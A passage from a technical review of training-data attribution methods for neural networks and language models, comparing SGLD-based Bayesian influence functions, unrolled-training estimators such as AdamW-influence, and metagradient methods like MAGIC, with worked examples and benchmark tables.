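Kreer and colleagues draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps. With step size η and a random batch of B training examples, each update is

θ ← θ − (η/2) · [ (nβ/B) · Σ ∇ℓ_k(θ) + γ(θ − θ*) ] + √η · z

where the sum runs over the batch and z contains a fresh standard normal number for each parameter. The gradient term moves the parameters downhill, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling.

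1. Load the checkpoint θ* and choose β, γ, η and the batch size.
2. Run SGLD for a burn-in period and discard these steps.
3. Compute the loss on every training example and every query, without gradients, and store the losses as one draw.
4. Take one SGLD step on a new random batch.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T draws, then run further chains from θ* with different random numbers.
6. Pool the draws and compute the covariance between each training example's losses and each query's losses. Reverse the sign.

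The result is a matrix with one row per training example and one column per query. The paper's pseudocode computes the covariance but leaves out the minus sign, so anyone who copies the code has to add it.

The burn-in matters because a chain that starts at a well-trained checkpoint has unusually low losses at first. Noise then raises the loss on nearly all texts until it levels off. If the program includes samples from this period, the shared rise produces a positive covariance between unrelated texts.

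Step 3 requires most of the computation. The Pythia-14M test described below used 1,200 draws and 4,352 sequences, or about 5.2 million forward passes. If training on a sequence takes as much computation as three forward passes, the BIF required roughly nine times as much computation as the 100 fine-tuning runs used to check it. However, the BIF gives separate scores for each of 4,096 training examples, which are hard to get from 100 runs.

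Storing the loss of each token separately also gives the influence of every training token on every query token. In Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained language model, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between "3" and "three", and between "She" and the French "elle". The whole-text results for the same model were less clear. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found training texts obviously connected to a query about an assistant's objectives. The researchers searched only 400 texts, and they did not retrain the model to test any of these links.

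### The link to damped influence functions

If the local posterior is close to a Gaussian with its centre at θ*, its covariance matrix is the inverse of βnH + γI, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Treating both losses as straight lines then gives

−Cov(m, q) ≈ −∇qᵀ (βnH + γI)⁻¹ ∇m

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the same approximation, with H written for the summed loss. Multiplying by β, to get the derivative with respect to the example's weight, turns it into

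−(1/n) · ∇qᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇m, with λ = γ/(nβ)

This is the damped classical influence score divided by n. The ratio of localization strength to nβ takes the place of the damping constant.

Take a model with one parameter and β = 1. Suppose the summed training loss has a curvature of 10, the localization strength is 2, and the gradients of the training example and the query are 2 and 3. The variance of the parameter is 1/(10 + 2), so the leading term of the BIF is

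−(2 × 3)/12 = −0.5

The next term involves the curvature of the two individual losses. If both have a curvature of 4, it equals

−½ × 4 × 4/12² ≈ −0.056

and the BIF is about −0.556. The second term arises because giving a curved training loss more weight narrows the distribution. With less variation in the parameter, the average loss on a curved query falls too, even if the gradients point in unrelated directions.

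In a model with many parameters, the second term becomes −½ · tr(H_q Σ H_m Σ), where H_q and H_m are the Hessians of the two losses and Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters. If neither loss curves downwards in any direction, this term can't be positive, so it makes training examples look more helpful.

The Gaussian approximation requires a Hessian without flat directions, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition. The local posterior is still well defined for these networks, and strong localization makes it closer to Gaussian. But stronger localization also makes the BIF more like a heavily damped influence function and removes some of the advantage of not assuming a Gaussian shape.

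### Inverse temperature and localization

Raising β concentrates the samples where the training loss is low, and raising γ concentrates them near the checkpoint. Because n and β appear only as a product in the sampler, Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single number. The table shows their settings, and its last two columns are calculated from them. The implied damping is γ/(nβ), and 2/(ηγ) is roughly the number of steps a plain SGLD chain takes to decorrelate along a flat direction.

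| Experiment | nβ | γ | Step size η | Chains × draws | Implied damping | Steps to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, similar images | 10 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 15 × 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Pythia-2.8B, related tokens | 2,000 | 7,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 1,000 | 3.5 | 357 |
| Pythia models, speed | 30 | 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 500 | 10 | 1,333 |
| ResNet-9, retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 100 | 50 | 20 |
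| Pythia-14M, fine-tuning | 800 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 300 | 62.5 | 20 |

These damping values are far above the values of about 0.001 to 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used for ASTRA. If most directions have a curvature well below 62.5, the leading term in the Pythia-14M test is close to gradient similarity (GradSim). This reasoning doesn't fit the image test, where the implied damping was 50 and the BIF still beat GradSim.

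Kreer and colleagues compare inverse temperature to the resolution at which we view the loss. They computed influence on a trained image network, Inception-v1. For a photo of a lemon, pictures of oranges scored as helpful under the BIF but harmful under EK-FAC. They suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell lemons from other fruit. They also found few strongly harmful examples with the BIF. The second-order term could contribute to both results, since it shifts scores towards helpfulness. They didn't retrain the network without the oranges to test which sign predicts the real effect.

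### Step size and number of draws

A small step size makes successive draws almost identical, and a large one makes the samples spread too widely or diverge. The next table shows the update applied to the one-parameter example, where the leading term should be −0.5. It leaves out the extra noise from random batches.

| Step size | Average estimate | Draws worth one independent draw |
|---|---|---|
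| 0.001 | −0.50 | 166 |
| 0.01 | −0.52 | 16 |
| 0.1 | −0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | Diverges | – |

More draws reduce random error but not the bias caused by a large step. If both lists of losses are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is the average of the products of matching entries. When the two losses are unrelated, each product has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of N independent products has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so the random error in the correlation is about 0.1 with 100 independent draws and about 0.01 with 10,000.

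The number of independent draws can be much smaller than the number of recorded ones. With the Pythia-14M settings, each step of plain SGLD moves 5% of the way back to the checkpoint along a flat direction, so about 20 draws are equivalent to one independent draw. Steeper directions need fewer. At the flat-direction rate, the 1,200 draws are equivalent to about 60 independent ones, which gives an error of 0.13 in each correlation.

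Kreer and colleagues found that versions of SGLD that rescale each parameter's steps, as the RMSprop optimizer does, gave better results over a wider range of settings. The calculation would differ for those samplers.

Summing scores over a random half of the data doesn't average out this noise, because the real differences between random halves grow no faster than the noise as more examples are summed. Suppose the true correlations with a query have a standard deviation of 0.1 across training examples, and sampling adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.13. The noise alone would then reduce a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.20 to about 0.12.

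Computing the scores twice, with separate sets of chains, shows how much sampling noise lowers the LDS. The noise multiplies the LDS by roughly the square root of the correlation between the two sets of scores. In this example, the correlation is 0.38, so the LDS is about 0.61 times what perfect sampling would give.

### Covariance or correlation

Kreer and colleagues also use a normalized BIF, which replaces the covariance with a correlation so that texts with highly variable losses don't dominate. Keenan and colleagues also chose correlation when they used loss samples to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They found that abnormal inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, which can dominate the covariance.

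Covariance is a better choice than correlation for predicting held-out loss. Correlation divides by each training example's standard deviation, which discards the size of the example's effect, much as TrackStar's cosine does. It also divides by the query's standard deviation, but this doesn't change the LDS because it rescales all the predictions for that query equally. Kreer and colleagues describe one implementation that uses correlations and another that uses covariances, and report that both gave the same LDS in the Pythia-14M test. The sequences in that test all had the same length, which probably made their standard deviations similar.

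### The fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M

Kreer and colleagues, who published the BIF at ICLR 2026, report one fine-tuning test in an appendix. They fine-tuned all the parameters of an intermediate Pythia-14M pretraining checkpoint for one pass over Wikipedia text. They used 4,096 training sequences and 256 queries, and trained 100 models on random halves of the training sequences. They computed all the estimates from fine-tuned checkpoints, so the test concerns reconstructions made after fine-tuning rather than forecasts made before it.

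| Estimate | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| GradSim | 0.198 |
| BIF | 0.110 |

The standard deviations were large, at 0.11 to 0.13. The BIF score is also the highest LDS found in a wide search over sampler settings. Tuning on separate subsets would probably lower it further. The researchers found that EK-FAC worked well with the software's default settings.

The fine-tuning was very light, since each run took only eight steps, with 2,048 sequences (half of the data) and a batch size of 256. The text also came from the Pile, on which Pythia was pretrained, so the models had little new to learn. The short runs may be why EK-FAC did only slightly better than GradSim. A longer run on unfamiliar text could produce a different ranking.

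### Was poor sampling to blame?

Kreer and colleagues believe the score is low because sampling in language models is difficult and the practice is still immature, not because the BIF itself is at fault. They expect better samplers and settings to close the gap. This is a conjecture, since they report no experiment that separates poor sampling from other causes. Their conference slides still list the choice of settings as an open limitation.

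The sampling-noise calculation makes their explanation plausible, because an error of 0.13 could roughly halve the LDS. But by the same calculation, the image test had only about 20 independent draws, and the BIF still matched EK-FAC there.

Another possible cause is that the sampler changed too few parameters. Kreer and colleagues say they sampled only the attention weights in their language experiments, except in a few cases, not including this one, where they also sampled the MLP layers. Fine-tuning changed every parameter, so the BIF would miss any effect that passes through the other layers, however many draws it used.

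The local posterior may also describe short fine-tuning poorly. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict retraining well if training with random batches resembles sampling from a posterior. Eight steps from a common checkpoint are unlikely to produce a distribution close to a posterior.

Three further runs would help to distinguish these causes:

- Increase the number of draws. If noise is the problem, the LDS should rise.
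- Sample all the parameters that fine-tuning changes. A higher LDS would point to the omitted layers.
- Compute a damped influence score with λ = γ/(nβ) on the same layers. If it does no better than the BIF, more sampling is unlikely to help.

Better sampling would also not solve the problem of large changes in the weight given to training examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples with the most influence on whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. They computed influence at the end of fine-tuning, then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted.

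The result is reason for caution about the BIF too, since both methods estimate the effect of a small change in a training example's weight. However, Luo and colleagues predicted the log-likelihood of sample refusals but measured how often the models declined to answer. A refusal can become more probable without becoming the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss predictions failed. In an appendix, they computed local BIFs at fine-tuning checkpoints, using SGLD with RMSprop scaling.

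### The image test on CIFAR-10

The BIF did much better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Kreer and colleagues used ResNet-9, an image network with about 2 million parameters, trained from scratch. They computed influence after training one model for eight passes over the data, then trained 100 new models on random subsets and measured their loss on 10,000 test images. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

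The BIF and EK-FAC had the same score to within the margin of error, although scores varied considerably between repetitions. The BIF scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when the researchers selected training images from a small part of the dataset, and slightly lower when they used a larger part. Both consistently scored higher than GradSim and TRAK, but TRAK used only one model instead of its usual several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

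The BIF's small advantage on less data may come from accounting for the shape of the loss beyond its curvature. The second-order term does matter more with less data, because the distribution is wider. Kreer and colleagues call this explanation tempting but say they can't rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation or some more mundane difference. They also trained the model used for the scores eight times as long as the retrained models, a mismatch that could affect all the methods.

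In the image test, Kreer and colleagues varied nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS changed little as long as the losses along the chain levelled off. But the LDS for Pythia-14M depended strongly on the settings, so stable results on images don't justify skipping the settings search on a language model.

### Speed on larger models

The strongest practical argument for the BIF is its speed on large models when there are few texts to compare. Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on pretrained Pythia models, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The BIF was about 100 times faster on the largest models. Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its curvature matrices to a million texts, a step needed only once per model. For Pythia-2.8B, the matrices took up 41 gigabytes of disk space.

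With enough queries, EK-FAC takes less compute than the BIF, because it reuses the fitted matrices, while the BIF requires a forward pass on each text at every draw. In the conference slides, Kreer and colleagues list about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens as the limits of their work so far.

They did not retrain the larger models, so the timing experiment does not measure accuracy. The chains were also probably too short. Each had 500 steps and no burn-in, but a plain SGLD chain with these settings takes about 1,333 steps to lose most of its dependence on its starting position in a flat direction. Starting from the checkpoint, the parameters would reach only about half of their intended variance in that direction by the last step. A fair speed comparison would measure how long each method takes to reach the same LDS.

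### Sampling low-rank adapters

When fine-tuning trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), it makes sense to sample only the adapter parameters. The sampler then explores the same parameters that training can change, and there are far fewer of them than in the full model. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a 2026 benchmark, describes Bayesian inference in general as far more tractable over adapter parameters than over all of a model's weights.

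So far, work on sampling adapters has aimed to improve predictions rather than estimate influence. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples adapters with a Langevin chain and combines their predictions. It also describes Laplace LoRA, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian around a fine-tuned adapter using a curvature estimate similar to K-FAC. One could compute a BIF from samples of this Gaussian. The samples would be independent and require no burn-in, but errors in the curvature estimate would carry over to the BIF.

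Adapters also complicate localization, because doubling the adapter matrix U and halving V leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes the parameters' distance from the checkpoint. The local posterior therefore depends on how training divided the update between U and V. Sampling may still help with forecasts. A classical score computed at the start of LoRA training misses the effect of V, because U is still zero. Random noise moves U away from zero, so the covariance can include the joint effect of the two matrices.

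### Predicting held-out loss without sampling

A Gaussian posterior lets us estimate some effects without drawing samples. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues use an algorithm that updates the mean and covariance of a Gaussian at each training step. Each training example adds a contribution to the numbers that describe the Gaussian. To estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, they subtract the group's current contributions.

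For one example with loss m, this gives approximately

change in the parameters = Σ ∇m

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian. At a minimum, Σ is the inverse Hessian of the summed loss, and the result is the classical influence function. But the equation also applies during training, when the slope is not zero. Common optimizers such as Adam already track quantities that can serve as a rough Σ, so the estimate adds little computation.

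The change in the model's output on the removed example has an even simpler form:

change in output = v · e

In this formula, v is the variance of that output under the Gaussian, and e is the prediction error. A model is therefore most sensitive to losing an example when its prediction for that example is both inaccurate and uncertain. In the four-number example, the variance is ¼ and the error on the data point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the predicted change is ¼ × −3 = −0.75, the same as the classical prediction. Using the error after removal, −4, gives the exact change of −1, but finding that error requires refitting.

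To predict held-out loss, we calculate this change for every training example, use it to estimate what the example's loss would have been without training on it, and average the estimates. For the four numbers, the average training loss is 1.75 and the estimated held-out loss is 2.73. Leaving out each number in turn and refitting gives 3.11, so the estimate closes most of the gap between the training loss and the refitted result.

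Nickl and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Their estimates, computed during training from the training data alone, followed the trend of the test NLL. For two small networks, their estimates of the effect of removing whole classes of clothing pictures also correlated well with test NLL. These experiments did not include language models or fine-tuning.

The method has a narrower use than the BIF. Leaving out training examples estimates the loss on new texts of the same kind. This could help a developer decide when to stop fine-tuning on legal documents, but it would not show that the model is getting worse at medical text. Near-duplicates also make the estimated loss too low, because removing one copy of a document changes little while another copy remains.

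## Estimating influence by following the fine-tuning run

Influence functions and the BIF both describe a model near a single checkpoint. They don't account for batch order, the learning rate at each step or the run's length. A developer who has recorded a fine-tuning run can instead calculate how leaving an example out of one step would have changed every later step, and therefore the final held-out loss. This calculation doesn't assume that training converged or that the loss has only one minimum. But it needs a finished run, so it can only reconstruct an example's influence after training.

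### How a change at one step reaches the end of the run

With plain gradient descent, each step changes the parameters by

θ ← θ − (η/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the B examples in the batch. If we leave example m out of step s, the parameters after that step differ from the recorded ones by

δ = (η/B) · ∇m

The next step then starts from a slightly different place. If H is the Hessian of the next batch's average loss, the slope there differs by about Hδ and the update by −ηHδ. The difference in the parameters becomes

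δ ← (I − ηH) δ

where I is the identity matrix. Every later step does the same with its own learning rate and Hessian. Multiplying the final difference by the query's gradient gives the predicted effect of the removal:

q(θ′_T) − q(θ_T) ≈ ∇q(θ_T)ᵀ · [ Π (I − η_t H_t) ] · (η_s/B) · ∇m

The product runs over all steps after s, with the last step on the left. The influence score is the negative of this quantity, because removing the example changes its weight in step s from 1 to 0.

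In a direction with curvature σ, each later step multiplies the change by 1 − ησ. If ησ is 0.5, half of the change remains after one step. If the curvature is zero, all of it remains, and if the curvature is negative, the change grows.

Suppose a run fits a single number θ with loss ½(θ − x)². θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses one data point. Training on 2, then 6, then 3 moves θ to 1, 3.5 and 3.25. The curvature is 1, so each step halves any earlier change to θ. The held-out point is 1, and the slope of its loss at the end of the run is 3.25 − 1 = 2.25.

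Without the 2, θ is lower by 1 after the first step, by 0.5 after the second and by 0.25 after the third. The predicted change in held-out loss is 2.25 × (−0.25) = −0.56. Rerunning the last two steps from 0 gives θ = 3 and an actual change of −0.53. The table shows the same calculation for each point, along with TracIn's prediction, which ignores the later steps.

| Point left out | Final change in θ | Predicted change in held-out loss | Real change | TracIn's prediction |
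|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at step 1 | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.53 | +1.00 |
| 6, at step 2 | −1.25 | −2.81 | −2.03 | 0 |
| 3, at step 3 | +0.25 | +0.56 | +0.59 | +0.63 |

The changes in θ are exact here because the training losses have constant curvature. The remaining error comes from treating the held-out loss as linear in θ.

### What each method keeps of the product

TracIn, the variant of GradSim that sums over several checkpoints, takes both gradients at the same checkpoint, so it measures how much a training step helps the query at that moment. In the example, TracIn scores the 2 as helpful because the first step moved θ from 0 to 1, exactly onto the held-out point. But the next step moved θ far past that point, and the first step only made it end up farther away.

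This makes TracIn a poor guide to the effect of removing an example from a long run. It is better suited to estimating the total change from fine-tuning, which is the sum of the immediate effects of small steps. LESS, a variant for selecting fine-tuning data, divides by the gradients' norms so that long answers don't dominate, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Like TrackStar's cosine, this discards the size of the effect.

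SGD-influence keeps the whole product, with a separate Hessian for each step. Hara and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues use a more efficient version that works backwards through the run and approximates each Hessian by the batch average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of one example.

SOURCE shortens the calculation by dividing the run into a few segments. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, treat the gradients and the curvature as constant on average within each segment. In a segment of K steps, a training example appears at random with an average weight of η/n per step, where n is the number of training examples. Adding up the effects of leaving it out gives

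(1/n) · (I − e^(−ηKH)) · H⁻¹ ∇m

Each later segment then multiplies this by its own e^(−ηKH). As with the constant push considered earlier, the result is close to GradSim in directions where training was too short for the parameters to settle, and close to the classical influence function in directions where training was long enough.

Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints. The segments can have different datasets, so SOURCE can also estimate how a pretraining text affects a model after fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, but fine-tuning often makes a model worse on its pretraining data.

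| Method | Treatment of later steps | Optimizer | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Ignores them | Learning rates only | Some checkpoints |
| SOURCE | One average factor per segment | Plain gradient descent, with an extension to others | A few checkpoints |
| SGD-influence | Full product, approximate Hessians | Plain gradient descent | Gradients from every step |
| AdamW-influence | Full product, approximate Hessians | AdamW | Gradients and optimizer averages from every step |
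| MAGIC | Exact derivative | Any smooth optimizer | A run that can be repeated exactly |

### Why Adam needs a different formula

Language-model fine-tuning rarely uses plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each parameter: a, of the gradient g, and v, of its square. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, at a rate c. Leaving out some small corrections, one step is

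a ← β₁a + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηc)θ − η · a/√v

The running average a spreads the effect of one gradient over many steps. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient supplies 10% of the average at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. Removing an example from one batch therefore directly changes several updates.

Dividing by √v causes a more serious problem, because the update is no longer proportional to the gradient. At the first step, after Adam corrects for starting its averages at zero, a equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g, so the parameter moves by η whether the gradient is 2 or 1. If removing an example halves the gradient, plain gradient descent would move half as far, but Adam moves as far as before. The removal still affects Adam's later steps, because it changes the stored averages.

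AdamW-influence, which Deng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, follows the changes in all three quantities. It starts by subtracting the example's gradient from the batch gradient. At every later step, the batch gradient differs by Hδ, so the changes in the averages and the parameters follow

δa ← β₁δa + (1 − β₁)Hδ

δv ← β₂δv + 2(1 − β₂) · g · Hδ

δ ← (1 − ηc)δ − η · ( δa/√v − a · δv / (2v^(3/2)) )

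with all the products and divisions taken parameter by parameter. These equations are linear in the three changes, so the later steps again form a product of matrices, but the matrices are larger. The method takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence.

Deng and colleagues restrict the calculation to a random selection of parameters, and for language models they average the results over ten selections. Random projection doesn't work here because it mixes the parameters, and Adam rescales each one separately.

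### Removing one example from one step

Deng and colleagues tested both formulas against the measured effect of removing one example from one step of a recorded run. For each language model, they did this for 50 random training examples, then correlated the predicted and measured effects across those examples. The LDS instead correlates across subsets.

They continued training the pretrained GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia text, using AdamW with a batch size of 32. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 512 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and measured the loss on summaries of conversations. The step counts below follow from the batch sizes.

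| Model and data | Steps | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 65,000 tokens | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 131,000 tokens | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.321 | 0.672 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.383 | 0.787 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| GPT-2, 262,000 tokens | 96 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.223 | 0.471 |
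| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.393 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 64 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled most of the correlations. Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, on small image networks trained from scratch with plain gradient descent. SGD-influence did much better than AdamW-influence on these networks. For one digit classifier trained at a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation was 0.707 for SGD-influence and 0.047 for AdamW-influence. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from matching the optimizer and not from some general advantage of the newer formula.

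The Llama runs used very low learning rates. With 512 examples and a batch size of 8, each run lasted 64 steps, but the learning rate was set to rise over the first 100, so it never reached two-thirds of the value in the table. When the same researchers fine-tuned this model on another dataset to test data selection, they used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than six times the highest in the table. The correlation at that rate would probably be lower still.

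Timing may also explain part of the agreement. If the learning rate is low at the start of a run, examples from early steps tend to have small effects, and a formula can predict this without distinguishing between the texts. For the image networks, Deng and colleagues also compared examples within the same step, which removes the effect of timing. The correlation within a step was nearly perfect close to the end of the run.

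### Learning rate and remaining steps

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of these methods into three categories. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the real training procedure, such as its optimizer, batches or learning rate schedule. Algorithm errors come from approximations, chiefly assuming that the effect of removing training data is linear. System errors come from rounding and from operations that give slightly different results each time. After they corrected for the optimizer in a digit classifier trained from scratch, nearly all the remaining error was in the estimated parameter change.

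These errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. At each step, the formula replaces the true response of the update with a straight line. The difference is roughly proportional to η times the square of the change δ, and it carries over into all later steps. For AdamW, Deng and colleagues estimate the new error in one parameter as

η · ( ‖δ‖²/√v + (Hδ)²/v )

where (Hδ)² and v are the values for that parameter. The first term reflects the changing curvature of the loss, and the second arises from Adam's rescaling. In two image networks, a total based on this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error.

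The initial change δ is proportional to η, so each later step adds an error proportional to η³, and K steps add about Kη³. The effect itself is proportional to η, so the relative error grows as Kη², as long as later steps neither shrink nor amplify the change much. By this rough estimate, doubling the number of steps doubles the relative error, and doubling the learning rate quadruples it.

The GPT-2 results fit this pattern. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, doubling the steps from 48 to 96 lowered the correlation only from 0.810 to 0.785. At 10⁻⁴, the same change lowered it from 0.672 to 0.327.

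### Differentiating the whole run

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) computes the exact derivative of a query's final loss with respect to each training example's weight, without approximating the Hessians or the optimizer. A derivative taken through the training process is called a metagradient.

1. Fine-tune the model with all randomness fixed, so that the run can be repeated exactly.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state, which includes Adam's averages as well as the parameters.
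3. Load the state before the last step and differentiate through that step. This gives the contribution of each example in the batch, and the gradient with respect to the earlier state.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the start of the run.
5. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps that used it.

One backward pass through the fine-tuning run scores every training example for one query, whereas following the effect of a change forward through the run would take a separate calculation for each example.

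The difficulty is storage, because the backward pass needs every intermediate state in reverse order. GPT-2 has about 125 million parameters, so a state, which contains each parameter and its two averages, takes 1.5 gigabytes. A run of 288 steps would fill 432 gigabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by saving only a few states and repeating parts of the training to recover the rest. Its algorithm, REPLAY, does this on shorter and shorter segments, so its storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

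*Bergson* adds a simpler scheme that stores more and recomputes less. For a 288-step run, it would save every 17th state, then reload each saved state in turn and repeat the 17 steps that follow it. This takes about one extra training run and stores about 34 states at a time.

An exact derivative is useful only if the final loss changes smoothly with the weights. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often gives infinite or unhelpful metagradients. In Adam, one cause is the square root of v, whose slope grows without bound as v approaches zero. Adding a small constant inside the root fixes this but slightly changes training. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of pretraining are enough to make later training smooth, which favours fine-tuning because it starts from a pretrained model.

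### Fine-tuning tests of MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on two language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for four passes over 4,608 sequences of Wikipedia text and used 50 queries. They also fine-tuned low-rank adapters for Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 exam questions. In both cases they computed the scores after training and kept all randomness fixed when retraining.

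When 1% of Gemma's fine-tuning data was removed, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also accurately predicted the size of the changes in loss.

*Bergson*'s repeat of the GPT-2 experiment allows a direct comparison.

| Estimate | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
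| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

This comparison favours MAGIC because it uses variations of one recorded run. SOURCE estimates an average over random batch orders, as Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix, and EK-FAC doesn't use the order at all. Neither could match MAGIC here even if it predicted the average effect perfectly. The developers advise using the method closest to an exact derivative that computing power allows. This makes sense for studying a particular model, but the table doesn't show that MAGIC would also predict a new run better.

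Given the GPT-2 results, the straight-line approximation alone probably doesn't explain the low correlation that Deng and colleagues found. MAGIC uses the same approximation, and with *Bergson*'s batch size of 64, the GPT-2 run had 288 steps and a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴. Both numbers are well above those in the 96-step run where AdamW-influence reached only 0.327. AdamW-influence also approximates the Hessians and uses only some of the parameters. However, the two tests removed different amounts of data, so computing MAGIC scores for Deng and colleagues' runs would better separate these causes.

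The largest fine-tuning test in *Bergson* used a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned adapters on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the loss for biosecurity questions. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The scores identified important tokens, but this experiment doesn't show how accurately they predict the size of a change in loss.

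### Reducing the cost of many queries

For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. Fifty queries therefore take the computation of 150 to 250 fine-tuning runs, more than retraining the 100 models of a typical LDS test. EK-FAC and TRAK need a lot of computation at the start, but little more for each additional query.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (September 2026) uses the linearity of differentiation to reduce the computation needed. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query losses gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If only the average held-out loss over 500 texts matters, one pass is enough to compute its exact derivative.

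Computing separate scores for each query is harder. The researchers run a limited number of backward passes on different combinations of queries, with one additional forward calculation for each, and estimate every query's scores from the results. They offer two ways of choosing the combinations, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE minimises the total squared error, which gives more weight to queries with large influence scores. SPELL gives all queries similar weight, so it does better on the LDS.

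The researchers tested this on a GPT-2-style model with 92 million parameters. They pretrained it on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned it for 256 steps on 2,048 more sequences from the same collection. Each query was the negative log-likelihood of a single token that followed a held-out sequence. They computed the scores after fine-tuning and checked them against 300 retrained models.

| Method, for 500 queries | Backward passes | LDS with 1% of data removed |
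|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.545 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.393 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.319 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.298 |

A tenfold saving therefore greatly reduces accuracy. MAGE's accuracy also differs sharply between queries, which its average doesn't show. With 600 queries and 300 passes, it reached 1.00 for the quarter of queries with the largest influence scores and 0.43 for the quarter with the smallest. The length of a query's gradient predicts almost perfectly which group the query belongs to, so a developer can check this before running any backward passes.

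The exact scores did equally well when the researchers removed 5% of the data, but in an image network trained from scratch, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78. The fine-tuning used familiar text and a learning rate of just 5 × 10⁻⁶, which probably kept the model in a range where a linear approximation works well. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text at a higher rate would be a harder test.

### Longer runs and models trained from scratch

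*MathaMAGICal* (November 2026) shows how MAGIC can fail on long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained arithmetic models with 86 or 152 million parameters from scratch. For the smaller size, they tried to differentiate through a full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward through the run. That rate multiplies the gradient by about 1.6 over 100 steps, but over the whole run the gradient exceeds the largest number the computer can represent. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

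Clipping the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite but not accurate. Two seeds gave LDS values of 0.22 and 0.17, which are statistically indistinguishable from zero with only 12 retrained models per seed.

Differentiating through only a short window after a saved checkpoint worked much better. The table shows the LDS when the researchers removed 1% of the window's data.

| Model | Steps in the window | Sequences per step | LDS |
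|---|---|---|---|
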